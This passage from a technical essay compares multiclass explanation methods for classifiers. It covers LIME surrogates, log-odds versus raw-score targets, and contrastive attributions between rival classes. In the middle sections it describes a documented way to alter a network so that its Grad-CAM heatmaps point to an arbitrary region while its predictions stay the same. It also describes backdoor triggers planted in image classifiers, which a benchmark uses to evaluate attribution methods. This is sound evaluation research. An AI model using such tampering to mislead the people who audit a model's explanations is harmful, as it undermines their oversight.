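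| Selection | R² for A | R² for B | R² for C | Distinct features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per class | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2 |
| u for all classes | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1 |
| u and v for all classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

With u alone, the surrogate for C explains almost nothing, and it predicts 0.155 for the explained input when the true probability is 0.03. Omitting v from the shared list also affects the explanation of A, because v best separates A from C, with a difference of 0.45 against 0.32 for u.

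The group penalty tends to favour classes whose probabilities vary a lot across the copies, because these classes contribute the largest coefficients to a row. If a rare class matters to the reader, the analyst can rescale each class's probabilities to the same variance for the selection step, then return to the original probabilities for the refit, which restores the zero sum. In this example, u would still be selected over v after rescaling, because the R² values for u alone add up to 1.67 over the three classes, and those for v alone add up to 1.33.

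### Counting the reader's budget

The first two rows of the table differ not only in fidelity and comparability but also in how much the reader has to think about. Separate selection with K = 1 already makes her consider two features. If she can handle two, the analyst can use both for every class, which makes every surrogate exact. More generally, refitting all the classes by least squares on the union of their separate lists can't lower any class's R² on the copies, since each surrogate keeps its original features. The refitted surrogates have more coefficients, six instead of three in the example.

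Separate lists of K features can contain up to mK different features. With five classes and the default limit of ten, a reader could see 50 different words. In the tennis-ball photograph, the three lists of four together include seven of the eight segments, leaving out only one. A shared list contains at most K features. It still has mK coefficients, but K of them are redundant because of the zero-sum property.

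Ribeiro and colleagues limit an explanation to K features because people can take in only so much, and they suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle. The limit should therefore apply to everything the user has to read. If she will see only the list for class A, a limit per class is right, and selecting features for A alone gives her the most faithful list of that length. If she will compare classes, the limit should apply to the total number of distinct features, and shared selection is the better choice.

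### Shared selection in practice

There seem to be no published linear surrogates that select features jointly for all classes. *bLIMEy* (2019), which describes how to assemble surrogate explainers from separate components, treats one-versus-rest training as a requirement for surrogates that predict probabilities, but the group lasso predicts the probabilities of all the classes at once without it. Many of the LIME variants that Knab and colleagues survey change other parts of the procedure. NormLIME, for example, combines LIME explanations across inputs, not across classes, into one global ranking of features. *LIMETREE* says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier method generated inherently consistent explanations of several classes. Its solution is a decision tree whose splits all the classes share. It is therefore unknown how much fidelity a linear surrogate would lose on real classifiers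 if it had to select the same features for every class.

*A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression* (2013) describes a fast algorithm for the group-penalised fit and its implementation in glmnet, an R package for penalised regression. The R version of LIME already depends on glmnet. In Python, a user can't simply pass a multi-task lasso to LIME as the regression method, because LIME gives that method only one class's probabilities at a time.

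As a workaround that needs no new fitting code, the user can request every class in a single call with `feature_selection` set to `none`, which keeps all the features. She then computes the length of each feature's row of coefficients and shows the K longest rows. This is a shared version of `highest_weights`, and each row still adds up to zero because it comes from the full fit. The returned R² values also describe the full fit, so she has to refit with only those K features to learn how faithful the short list is.

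## Fitting to probabilities, log-odds or raw scores

So far, every surrogate has used a class's probability as its target, the quantity that the regression reproduces. The analyst can instead transform the probability before fitting, or use the raw score that the classifier computes before softmax. The copies and features stay the same, but the coefficients change, and in the running example the coefficient of x1 changes sign.

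### Four targets for one class

Let class $k$ have probability $p_k$ and raw score $s_k$. Besides $p_k$ itself, the surrogate can also be fitted to the log-probability, $\ln p_k$, which measures proportional changes, so a fall in $p_k$ from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If $k$ is the correct class, the log-probability is also the usual training loss with its sign reversed, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*.

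The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$, compare the class with all its rivals combined. They are zero when the class has a probability of one half, and they have no upper or lower limit. The raw score $s_k$ has no limits either, but it doesn't compare the class with its rivals. An analyst can compute the first three targets from the probabilities alone, but needs access to the classifier's raw scores for the fourth.

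For class A in the running example, the four fits give:

| Target | x1 | x2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.066 | +0.599 | 0.999 |
| Log-probability | −0.179 | +1.134 | 0.987 |
| Log-odds | −0.434 | +3.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw score | +1.000 | +3.000 | 1.000 |

The R² values are not strictly comparable, because each one describes the variation in a different quantity. The coefficients also have different units. On average, x1 lowers the probability of A by 6.6 percentage points, multiplies that probability by about 0.84, and multiplies the odds by about 0.65. (The last two are geometric averages.)

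Several surrogate methods use log-odds. *CLIMAX* (2023) fits a LIME-style weighted linear model to them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does the same for language models. Its features are the sentences of a supplied document, and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's whole response. It uses log-odds because probabilities are bounded, which makes them an awkward target for linear regression. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses log-odds for the same reason.

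The software library SHAP lets the user choose the scale. Its Kernel SHAP method uses a weighted linear regression to compute Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of the other features. By default, it explains the model's output as it is. A "logit" option converts probabilities to log-odds, which the documentation describes as "more naturally additive".

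With more than two classes, log-odds coefficients lose the zero-sum property. The log-odds coefficients of x1 for A, B and C are −0.434, +1.205 and −1.349, which add up to −0.578. An analyst who uses log-odds therefore cannot check the lists by adding them up, or work out the last class's list from the others.

### Why the sign of x1 changes

The log-odds of A are A's raw score minus a term for the rivals:

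$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}=s_A-\ln\left(e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}\right).$$

Adding x1 raises $s_A$ by 1. It also raises B's score from 0 to 2, which increases the rivals' term from ln 2 = 0.693 to ln(e² + 1) = 2.127, a rise of 1.434. A's log-odds therefore change by 1 − 1.434 = −0.434. So x1 raises A's score but raises the rivals' term more, and of the three targets only the raw score leaves that term out.

The same comparison works for any softmax classifier. Let $\partial s_r$ be the rate at which a small increase in some feature changes the raw score of class $r$, and define

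$$D_k=\partial s_k-\sum_{r\neq k}\frac{p_r}{1-p_k}\,\partial s_r .$$

This is the feature's effect on class $k$ minus its average effect on the rivals, where a more probable rival gets more weight. Differentiating the softmax function then gives

$$\partial\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=D_k,\qquad \partial\ln p_k=(1-p_k)\,D_k,\qquad \partial p_k=p_k(1-p_k)\,D_k .$$

*ECSEL* (2026), which introduces a classifier built from explicit equations, gives an equivalent form of the rule for probabilities. A feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the classes' scores. In the running example, x1's effects on the scores of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, so it raises the probability of A only where C is more probable than B. C is never more probable than B between x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, because B's score is never below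 C's in that range.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to draw a heatmap of the image regions that affect a class's score. The heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's raw-score heatmap and each rival class's. Explaining a probability therefore already combines comparisons with rivals, and the classifier determines their weights regardless of the reader's question.

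### When the classifier is nearly certain

The factors in front of $D_k$ determine how sensitive each target is at extreme probabilities. The factor for the probability, $p_k(1-p_k)$, is 0.25 when $p_k$ is one half and less than 0.001 when $p_k$ is 0.999. The factor for the log-probability, $1-p_k$, approaches zero only when $p_k$ is near 1, so the log-probability still reflects changes in a very improbable class. The log-odds have no factor that shrinks at either extreme.

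If A's raw score in the running example were 10 higher on every copy, the classifier would give A a probability above 0.999 whichever features were present. The probability surrogate's coefficients would shrink to about −0.00003 for x1 and +0.0001 for x2, but the log-odds coefficients would still be −0.434 and +3.

Tiny coefficients are correct if the reader wants to know what would change the prediction, since removing x1 and x2 would change almost nothing. They are less useful if the reader wants to know which features make the classifier confident. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for attributing a language model's output to its internal components, explains raw scores because the gradient through the softmax vanishes for very confident predictions. Log-odds avoid this problem too, so it is a reason to avoid probabilities but not to choose raw scores over log-odds.

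Log-odds can also exaggerate small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A rise in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. The coefficients of a surrogate fitted to log-odds may therefore reflect differences that no reader would care about. When the probability is exactly 0 or 1, as it can be for a decision tree or a random forest, the log-odds are infinite. The analyst then has to clip the probabilities at some limit, such as 0.000001, and this choice can greatly affect the coefficients.

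At any single point, a feature's effect has the same sign for all three targets computed from probabilities, because the factors are positive. The surrogates' coefficients can still differ in sign, since each coefficient averages over many copies and the copies with the most influence differ between targets. Suppose a feature raises a class's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 when a second feature is present and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 when the second is absent. With equal weights, its coefficient is −0.046 for the probability but +0.95 for the log-odds. This can happen even with two classes.

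### Forecasts below 0 or above 1

A linear surrogate adds up the effects of its features, but probabilities are bounded between 0 and 1. In the running example, C has a probability of 0.333 for the copy with no features. Adding x1 alone lowers it by 0.243, and adding x2 alone lowers it by 0.288. Adding both can't lower it by the sum of the two effects, because that would make the probability negative. The least-squares coefficients are a compromise, which is why C's surrogate predicted −0.04 for the explained input.

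The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes two remedies. One is to fit the surrogate to raw scores, which are unbounded like the surrogate's output, but the coefficients then describe changes that are further removed from the classifier's decision. The other is to pass the linear surrogate's output through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that converts log-odds into probabilities. This keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, but the coefficients no longer add up to a change in probability.

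Fitting a surrogate directly to the log-odds and then converting its forecasts to probabilities closely resembles the second remedy. For C, this surrogate forecasts 0.014 for the explained input, where the true probability is 0.016. Its error is at most 0.03 on any copy, compared with about 0.05 on every copy for the surrogate fitted to the probability. If a surrogate is fitted to log-probabilities instead, its converted forecasts can't fall below 0, but they can exceed 1.

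However, log-odds can be nonlinear even when the raw scores are linear. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so they are linear too. With three, they are the class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of its rivals' exponentiated scores, and that logarithm is usually curved. In the table, the surrogate fits A's log-odds perfectly only because x2 doesn't affect A's rivals, whereas C's surrogate has an R² of 0.988.

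### Shift invariance

The main objection to explaining a single raw score is that the classifier's predictions do not determine it. Add the same quantity $g(x)$ to every class's raw score, and softmax returns the same probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{s_k+g}}{\sum_r e^{s_r+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{g}\sum_r e^{s_r}}=p_k .$$

The quantity $g$ can be any function of the input, as long as it is the same for all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this to show that the gradients of a raw score can be changed arbitrarily without changing any prediction or the training loss. They conclude that individual raw scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", although much of the work on image explanations relies on them.

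Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why raw-score gradients usually highlight sensible parts of an image if they can be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the raw scores act as an implicit model of the images themselves. Up to a constant, $s_k$ would then be the logarithm of how common images like $x$ are in class $k$. This would make it the sum of $\ln p_k$, which concerns the choice between classes, and a term for how typical the image is overall, which all the classes share.

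To test the hypothesis, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, adding a penalty that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and making the match worse had the opposite effect. The penalty lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, so the clearer gradients did not come from a better classifier. A sensible-looking raw-score explanation may therefore reflect what images of a class look like more than why the network chose that class.

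Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem by modifying VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the upper left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class's raw score. The network's output probabilities stayed exactly the same. But Grad-CAM heatmaps drawn from the raw scores for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all concentrated on the upper left corner, while heatmaps drawn from the probabilities did not change.

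Lerma and Lucas illustrate the effect with only a few images, but the predictions provably stay the same for every image. Further training would not remove the added connection, because the connection does not affect the loss. Someone could plant such a change in a public model to discredit it, and users would have trouble noticing. Lerma and Lucas also think a similar shift could arise by accident in ordinary training.

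### Why the problem carries over to surrogates

Both results concern gradients, which LIME never computes, but they still apply to LIME because its explanations are additive. With the same copies and features and a fixed penalty, the coefficients for $s_k+g$ are those for $s_k$ plus those for $g$, so any shift in the raw scores carries over to the explanation.

In the running example, subtracting 5·x1 from every raw score gives A a score of −4·x1 + 3·x2, B a score of −3·x1 and C a score of −5·x1. The probabilities don't change, but A's coefficient for x1 falls from +1 to −4. Subtracting x1 instead would make it zero. The right choice of linear $g$ can give A's raw-score surrogate any coefficients.

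Existing theory also links surrogates directly to gradients. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that when LIME explains a linear function on tabular data, its average coefficients are proportional to the function's partial derivatives. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that a superpixel's coefficient for a linear function is the change in the function's value when the superpixel's original pixels replace the painted-over ones. In Lerma and Lucas's altered network, the added quantity depends mainly on the upper left of the image, so a surrogate fitted to the network's raw scores should give the superpixels there large coefficients for every class.

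Even unaltered raw scores have the same problem. Since $s_k=\ln p_k+\ln\sum_r e^{s_r}$, a raw-score coefficient is the log-probability coefficient plus a second part that is identical for all classes. For class A and feature x1, the raw-score coefficient of +1 is the sum of −0.179 and 1.179. The second part makes this coefficient positive, even though softmax cancels it and it has no effect on any prediction.

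Adding the same amount to every class's raw score doesn't change the probabilities, log-probabilities or log-odds, or the difference between two classes' raw scores. Two papers on DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, offer another repair. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) subtracts from each weight into the softmax layer its mean over all the classes, so that an input which helps every class equally gets no credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) applies the same subtraction to the contributions themselves. For x1, the raw-score coefficients 1, 2 and 0 become 0, +1 and −1, which makes x1 exactly neutral for A. This differs from the log-odds result because the mean counts every class equally, however improbable it is.

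### The case for raw scores

The usual argument for raw scores is that they are unbounded and closer to linear. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper illustrates this with the output $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With inputs of 50 and 0, DeepLIFT gives the first input a contribution of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, each gets 0.25, so the first input's contribution halves even though it adds twice as much to the raw score. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) similarly finds that in two-class regression models, a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds depends only on that feature, while its Shapley value for the probability also depends on all the other features.

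Both cases have two classes and a single raw score, which equals the log-odds. They give good reasons to prefer log-odds to probabilities, but they can't show that a raw score is better than log-odds when there are three classes. The same is true of the advice in SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* that the unbounded scale is better for adding and subtracting, and corresponds to "evidence" in the information theory sense.

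Only raw scores show evidence that rival classes share. In the guitar photograph, a superpixel might raise the scores of "electric guitar" and "acoustic guitar" equally. If those two classes already had nearly all the probability, the probability and log-odds of "electric guitar" would hardly change. Its raw score would rise, which helps locate the guitar in the picture. But a superpixel that raised every class's score equally would look the same in one class's list, even though it had no effect on the prediction.

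A raw-score coefficient also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its layers, makes this objection to methods that add up contributions to raw scores. It includes the softmax in its calculation, so its contributions add up to the change in probability.

### Tests of the two targets

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It introduces BackX, a benchmark for which the right explanation is known. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues retrained image classifiers on data in which some images carried a small pattern, the trigger, and a false label. Each retrained classifier assigns almost any image with the trigger to one target class, so a good explanation of that prediction should point to the trigger.

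For each attribution method, they replaced the pixels it ranked highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the method had found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the target class. They measured how often the network still predicted it (the attack success rate) and what share of the trigger's pixels the method had found (trigger recall). They used CIFAR-10 (10 classes), the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB (43) and ImageNet (1,000). With a half-transparent trigger, the networks put at least 99.8% of triggered images in the target class, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, for example from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

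Yang and colleagues tested nine methods, and the better target depended on the type:

| Type of method | Methods tested | Better target |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from a late layer, such as Grad-CAM | 2 | Probability |
| Gradients at the input | 3 | Mixed on attack success rate, raw score on trigger recall |
| Gradients added up along a path to the input | 4 | Raw score |

They plot the differences without giving the values. Each method worked better with the same type of output whether they scored the repaired images by raw scores or by probabilities. The advantage of raw scores in trigger recall fits Srinivas and Fleuret's account. Trigger recall measures how well an explanation finds a pattern, and raw scores may be better for showing where the pattern is than why one class beat another.

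The gap between the two targets narrowed as the number of classes rose. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes, but that explanation is doubtful because a confident network still gives nearly all the probability to one class. Another possible explanation follows from the formulas above. At a single input, gradients of the probability rank the pixels in the same order as $D_k$, which differs from the raw-score gradient only by the average of the rival classes' gradients. When there are many rivals, their gradients may partly cancel, making the difference smaller. The trend was also observed on only three datasets, which differ in image size and network as well as in the number of classes.

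BackX's results conflict with the earlier advice of Lerma and Lucas, who recommended raw scores for Grad-CAM, because its gradients can vanish, and probabilities for path methods, because these pass through less certain inputs. The results instead support using probabilities for Grad-CAM and raw scores for path methods. BackX is also inconsistent about its later experiments, in which the path methods explain raw scores according to the main text but probabilities according to the appendix.

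The choice of target matters when testing explanations as well as when computing them. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring pixel-removal tests by the change in probability or accuracy, because softmax can cancel a change in a raw score. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) follows this practice in a test on 300 sentences, recording a language model's probability for its predicted word instead of the raw score used in the original protocol.

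BackX does not cover local surrogates such as LIME and SHAP, which Yang and colleagues considered unreliable and computationally demanding. Surrogates resemble path methods more than plain gradients because they also evaluate the classifier away from the explained input, where it is often less certain. Vanishing gradients are therefore a weak reason to fit a surrogate to raw scores. If the classifier stays nearly certain on most of the perturbed copies, log-odds solve the same problem and don't change when the same amount is added to every class's raw score.

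## One class against a named rival

A surrogate fitted to log-odds compares a class with all its rivals at once, but readers often have one rival in mind. Someone who sees Inception label the guitar photograph "electric guitar" will want to know why the label wasn't "acoustic guitar", and probably doesn't care about the hundreds of other classes. An explanation for this reader should compare those two classes.

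### Why P rather than Q?

The philosopher Peter Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" They contrast what happened with an alternative, called the foil. For a classifier, the foil is the rival class. A cause can explain the outcome relative to one foil but not another. In Lipton's example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the same drought, it can't explain why India had a famine and they didn't, but India's failure to build up food reserves might.

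According to Lipton, a good answer usually cites a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart on the foil's side. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice if Oxford sent none, but Lewis's wish to be near good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places.

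Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences that work against each other. A linear attribution gives each difference a signed number and adds them. In the running example, x2 favours A over B by 3 points of raw score and x1 favours B over A by 1, so A leads by 2.

### Attributing a difference

A contrastive attribution of class $a$ against class $b$ attributes the difference between their outputs, $f_a(x)-f_b(x)$, to the input features. The outputs can be raw scores or probabilities. For a local surrogate, the analyst computes this difference for every altered copy of the input and fits the usual weighted sum to the results. A positive coefficient means that the feature favours $a$ over $b$.

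In the running example, the fits give these coefficients:

| Contrast | x1, raw scores | x2, raw scores | x1, probabilities | x2, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | +3 | −0.268 | +1.017 |
| A against C | +1 | +3 | +0.071 | +0.780 |
| B against C | +2 | 0 | +0.338 | −0.237 |

So x1 counts against A relative to B and for A relative to C, on either scale. Without a named rival, there was no clear answer to whether x1 counts for or against A.

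Raw scores are safe to use here because adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the difference between two of them. An analyst without access to the raw scores can compute this difference from the probabilities, since $s_a-s_b=\ln(p_a/p_b)$.

Differences in probability are easier to read, but they also depend on classes other than the two being compared. The last row of the table shows this for x2, which affects neither B's raw score nor C's and leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Its coefficient is still −0.237, because x2 moves probability to A, and B's probability falls by more than C's because it is higher to begin with.

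The two scales can even give a feature opposite directions at the explained input. Adding x1 to the copy (0, 1) makes A about 55 times as probable as C instead of 20 times, but the gap between their probabilities shrinks slightly, from 0.864 to 0.851, because B's probability rises and A's falls. The coefficient of +0.071 is positive only because the gap widens by more on the copies without x2. The difference in raw scores is the better target for a question about exactly two classes.

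### Combining and subtracting explanations

K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but K − 1 contrasts with a common class determine all of them. For example, the contrast of B against C equals the contrast of A against C minus the contrast of A against B. For x1, this gives 1 − (−1) = 2 in raw scores. With 1,000 classes, 999 contrasts determine all 499,500 pairs.

This works because least squares is linear in its target. For the same reason, the analyst can subtract two existing explanations instead of fitting a new one. Shapley values are also linear, and Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, state the equivalent rule for them. They explain each class's probability separately and note that the attribution of $f_i-f_j$ is the attribution of $f_i$ minus that of $f_j$.

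One of Chen and Guo's examples is a contrast of this kind, although they don't present it as one. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a sentence probabilities of being positive, neutral and negative. Chen and Guo explain the sentence's expected sentiment, which scores the three classes +1, 0 and −1, so it equals p(positive) − p(negative). A sentence reporting strong earnings scores 0.94, compared with −0.04 for a bland baseline sentence, and the word "strong" accounts for 0.95 of the increase. The neutral class still matters, because moving 0.4 of probability from negative to positive raises the score by 0.8, while moving it from neutral to positive raises the score by only 0.4.

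Subtracting one class's explanation from another's is unreliable when the method has already discarded part of each, as when it selects features separately for each class or shows only positive values in a heatmap. Fitting the surrogate directly to the difference between the two classes' probabilities avoids the problem with separately selected features. In the earlier example with features u and v, a one-feature surrogate fitted to p(A) − p(C) selects v and gives it the correct coefficient, which subtracting the separate lists did not do.

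### How the rivals make up a one-versus-rest answer

One-versus-rest explanations combine these contrasts in a fixed way. As the formula for $\partial p_k$ showed, a feature's effect on a class's probability depends on its effect on that class's raw score, $\partial s_k$, minus a weighted average of its effects on the rivals' scores. The weights add up to one, so for class A the formula becomes

$$\partial p_A=p_A\sum_{r\neq A}p_r\,(\partial s_A-\partial s_r).$$

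Each term in the sum is A's contrast with one rival, weighted by that rival's probability. For x1 at the input (1, 1), the contrast with B contributes 0.867 × 0.117 × (−1) = −0.102, and the contrast with C contributes 0.867 × 0.016 × 1 = +0.014, for a total of −0.088. A one-versus-rest explanation therefore counts x1 as evidence against A mainly because B is the more probable rival.

The surrogate's coefficient splits in the same way. As x1 rises from 0 to 1, B contributes a total of −0.109 and C a total of +0.043, averaged over copies with and without x2. These add up to the one-versus-rest coefficient of −0.066.

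A feature that favours A over every rival, as x2 does, must raise p(A). One-versus-rest and contrastive answers can differ in sign only when a feature favours A over some rivals and not others. This can happen whether the probability coefficient is large or small, and a small coefficient may be the sum of two large effects that cancel.

A full set of one-versus-rest gradients contains the pairwise contrasts, since $\partial s_A-\partial s_B=\partial p_A/p_A-\partial p_B/p_B$. At (1, 1), the gradients of p(A) and p(B) for x1 are −0.088 and +0.105. Dividing each by its probability and subtracting gives −0.101 − 0.899 = −1, the contrast in raw scores. A reader who sees only A's list can't calculate this.

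### Weighting rivals by their probability

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), build an explanation method for image classifiers on this identity. They start from heatmaps computed from one class's raw score, such as Grad-CAM's, and object that a region important for one class may be just as important for another. They consider three ways to subtract the rivals:

- The mean contrast subtracts the average of all the rivals' explanations.
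- The max contrast subtracts the explanation of the rival with the highest raw score.
- The weighted contrast subtracts an average in which each rival's weight is its share of the rivals' total probability.

For x1 and class A in the running example, the mean contrast is 1 − (2 + 0)/2 = 0, the max contrast is 1 − 2 = −1, and the weighted contrast is −0.76, because B has 88% of the rivals' combined probability. By the identity above, the weighted contrast is proportional to the gradient of the probability. Wang and Wang prove that this proportionality holds for a range of gradient-based methods, so the user can get a weighted contrast by running an existing method on the probability instead of the raw score.

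One experiment used nine networks and nudged the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet images in the direction given by the sign of each explanation. Nudges based on the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy the most. Changes in the raw score did not track changes in accuracy.

Another experiment kept only the image regions with positive values for a class and blurred the rest. It used five datasets of similar-looking classes, such as bird species and car models, and included only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. On the bird images, the second class initially had 29.0% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only its positive Grad-CAM regions raised this share to 40.6% when the heatmap explained the raw score and to 77.6% when it explained the weighted contrast.

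This experiment did not include the max contrast, the natural competitor. The relative probability of the top two classes depends only on the difference between their raw scores, and the max contrast attributes exactly that difference. Wang and Wang instead compare the max contrast with the weighted contrast on example heatmaps. For the top two classes, the max contrast gives two maps that are exact opposites and leaves out the third class. In one photograph of a bird, the weighted contrast shows that the head supports the third most probable species more than the first. This is useful to a reader interested in all the rivals, but the third class is a distraction for a reader who asked about only one.

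Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of this work. They found an error in the published equation for nudging the pixels, and learned from Wang and Wang that the nudges had been three times as large as the paper reported. With these corrections, they reproduced the main numerical results. In the bird experiment, the second class's share rose from 28.8% to 46.1% with raw-score heatmaps and to 75.9% with the weighted contrast, even when both methods blurred the same number of pixels. The heatmaps, however, had much larger negative areas than the published ones. In the nudging experiment, both the max and the weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy.

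Eriksson and colleagues also tested the images excluded from the original experiment, in which the second class had a probability below 0.1. On average, the top class held 98.5% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping its positive regions left this share almost the same for both methods, at 98.1% with the raw-score heatmap and 97.9% with the weighted contrast. Keeping its negative regions still produced somewhat different results, at 44.2% and 35.1% respectively. They suggest that the explanations for many improbable rivals partly cancel out when averaged, so little is subtracted from the original explanation. A weighted contrast is therefore most useful when the classifier gives substantial probability to a few classes. If the classifier is confidently wrong, the user can still choose the correct class as the rival and attribute the difference in raw scores.

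### Circular evaluation

The review's most important criticism applies well beyond this method. Eriksson and colleagues point out that Wang and Wang measure an explanation's quality with class probabilities in all their numerical results, so a method that attributes the probability should beat one that attributes the raw score almost by construction.

In the running example, the result depends on the choice of test. Removing x1 from the explained input lowers A's raw score from 4 to 3, so a test based on raw scores confirms the explanation of the raw score, in which x1 supports A. The same removal raises A's probability from 0.867 to 0.909, so a test based on probabilities confirms the explanation of the probability, in which x1 counts against A.

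Such tests are still useful for comparing methods that explain the same quantity, because a method can explain that quantity badly. A surrogate with low fidelity, for instance, will poorly predict the effects of removing features. But the tests can't show whether a reader should ask about the probability, the raw score or a difference between two classes. Planted triggers, as in BackX, are less circular because the experimenter knows which pixels caused the prediction. They don't settle the choice between rivals either, since a trigger that pushes an image into one class favours that class over all the others.

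### Contrasts between concepts

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) attributes the raw-score difference between two classes to visual concepts instead of pixels or superpixels. The method factors a network's internal activations for images of one class into ten recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. Each image has a coefficient for each concept, which measures how strongly that pattern is present.

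To explain an image, the method starts with every concept coefficient at zero and raises them together to their actual values, adding up the gradient of the raw-score difference $s_a-s_b$ along the way. A concept's score is its share of the total change in this difference. If the part of the network above the concepts is linear, the score is the concept's coefficient times its effect on the difference, as in a linear surrogate.

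Each score splits into an effect on the target class and an effect on the rival:

$$\text{CCI}_i=P_i+Q_i .$$

$P_i$ is the amount that concept $i$ adds to the target's raw score, and $Q_i$ is the negative of the amount it adds to the rival's. For x1 in the running example, $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are +1 and −2 for A against B, and +1 and 0 for A against C.

The main example is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, distinguishing beagles from English foxhounds, which it often confuses. One beagle concept strongly favoured the foxhound, although a conventional ranking would show only that it matters for "beagle". Another concept was important for beagles in general but did little to separate the two breeds. Several concepts had large effects on both breeds' raw scores, and these effects partly cancelled. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which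 the network confuses with beagles less often.

Visser and colleagues then tested 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by deleting the two highest-ranked concepts and measuring the change in the raw-score difference. Deleting these concepts moved the difference in the predicted direction more than deleting concepts chosen at random or by a conventional importance ranking. The advantage over the conventional ranking was greater for concepts that favoured the rival. The test measures the same quantity the method attributes, so it has the circularity problem too. It does show that the scores predict the effects of deletion, which was not guaranteed because the ten concepts only approximate the activations. Because of this approximation, Visser and colleagues trust the ranks and signs of the scores more than their exact sizes.

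They also varied the rival for twelve target classes, from close relatives to distant categories. When the rival was close, deleting the top concepts also changed broader comparisons, such as dogs against everything else. With a more distant rival, the change was more specific to the chosen pair. One would expect this if similar classes share concepts, because the shared effects cancel in the difference between their raw scores.

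### Rules and ordered classes

A contrastive explanation can also be a set of decision rules. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) train a small decision tree to separate the rival class from all other classes, using altered or sampled inputs weighted by proximity as in LIME. They then find the leaf that contains the explained input and the nearest leaf that predicts the rival. The explanation is the set of rules on the path to the rival's leaf that aren't also on the path to the input's leaf.

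On three small datasets and four kinds of classifier, these explanations averaged 1.33 rules, and the trees matched the classifiers with an F1 score of 0.93. In some cases on the diabetes data, the tree showed no difference between the two classes. The explanations are appealingly short, but the tree separates B from everything else, so it answers "Why not B?" more directly than "Why A rather than B?". The method is also asymmetric, because exchanging the two classes requires training a different tree, whereas it only changes the sign of a linear contrast.

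van der Waa and colleagues illustrate the method with a dialogue about an iris flower that the system classifies as setosa. Asked why it isn't versicolor, the system replies that the petal width would have to be at most 0.8 cm and the sepal width above 3.3 cm. This appears to be the wrong way round. In the standard iris data, every setosa has a petal width of at most 0.6 cm and every versicolor one of at least 1 cm. Contrastive explanations are easy to reverse by accident, so it helps to write the direction of the comparison next to every number.

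When classes have a natural order, such as low, medium and high risk, an explainer can use that order to choose the rivals. *LIME* in the Python library ordinal-xai fits two surrogates, one comparing the predicted class with higher classes and the other with lower classes. By default it includes all of them, but the user can restrict each comparison to the adjacent class. A reader can then see which features kept a "medium" prediction from being "high" and which kept it from being "low". The surrogates are logistic regressions or decision trees. They learn from the predicted class of each copy, not its probabilities, so they can't distinguish a narrow decision from a clear one.

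### Evidence that both classes share

A contrast between two classes hides whatever supports both equally, such as a superpixel that raises the scores of both kinds of guitar by the same amount. A reader could wrongly conclude that the superpixel played no part in the prediction.

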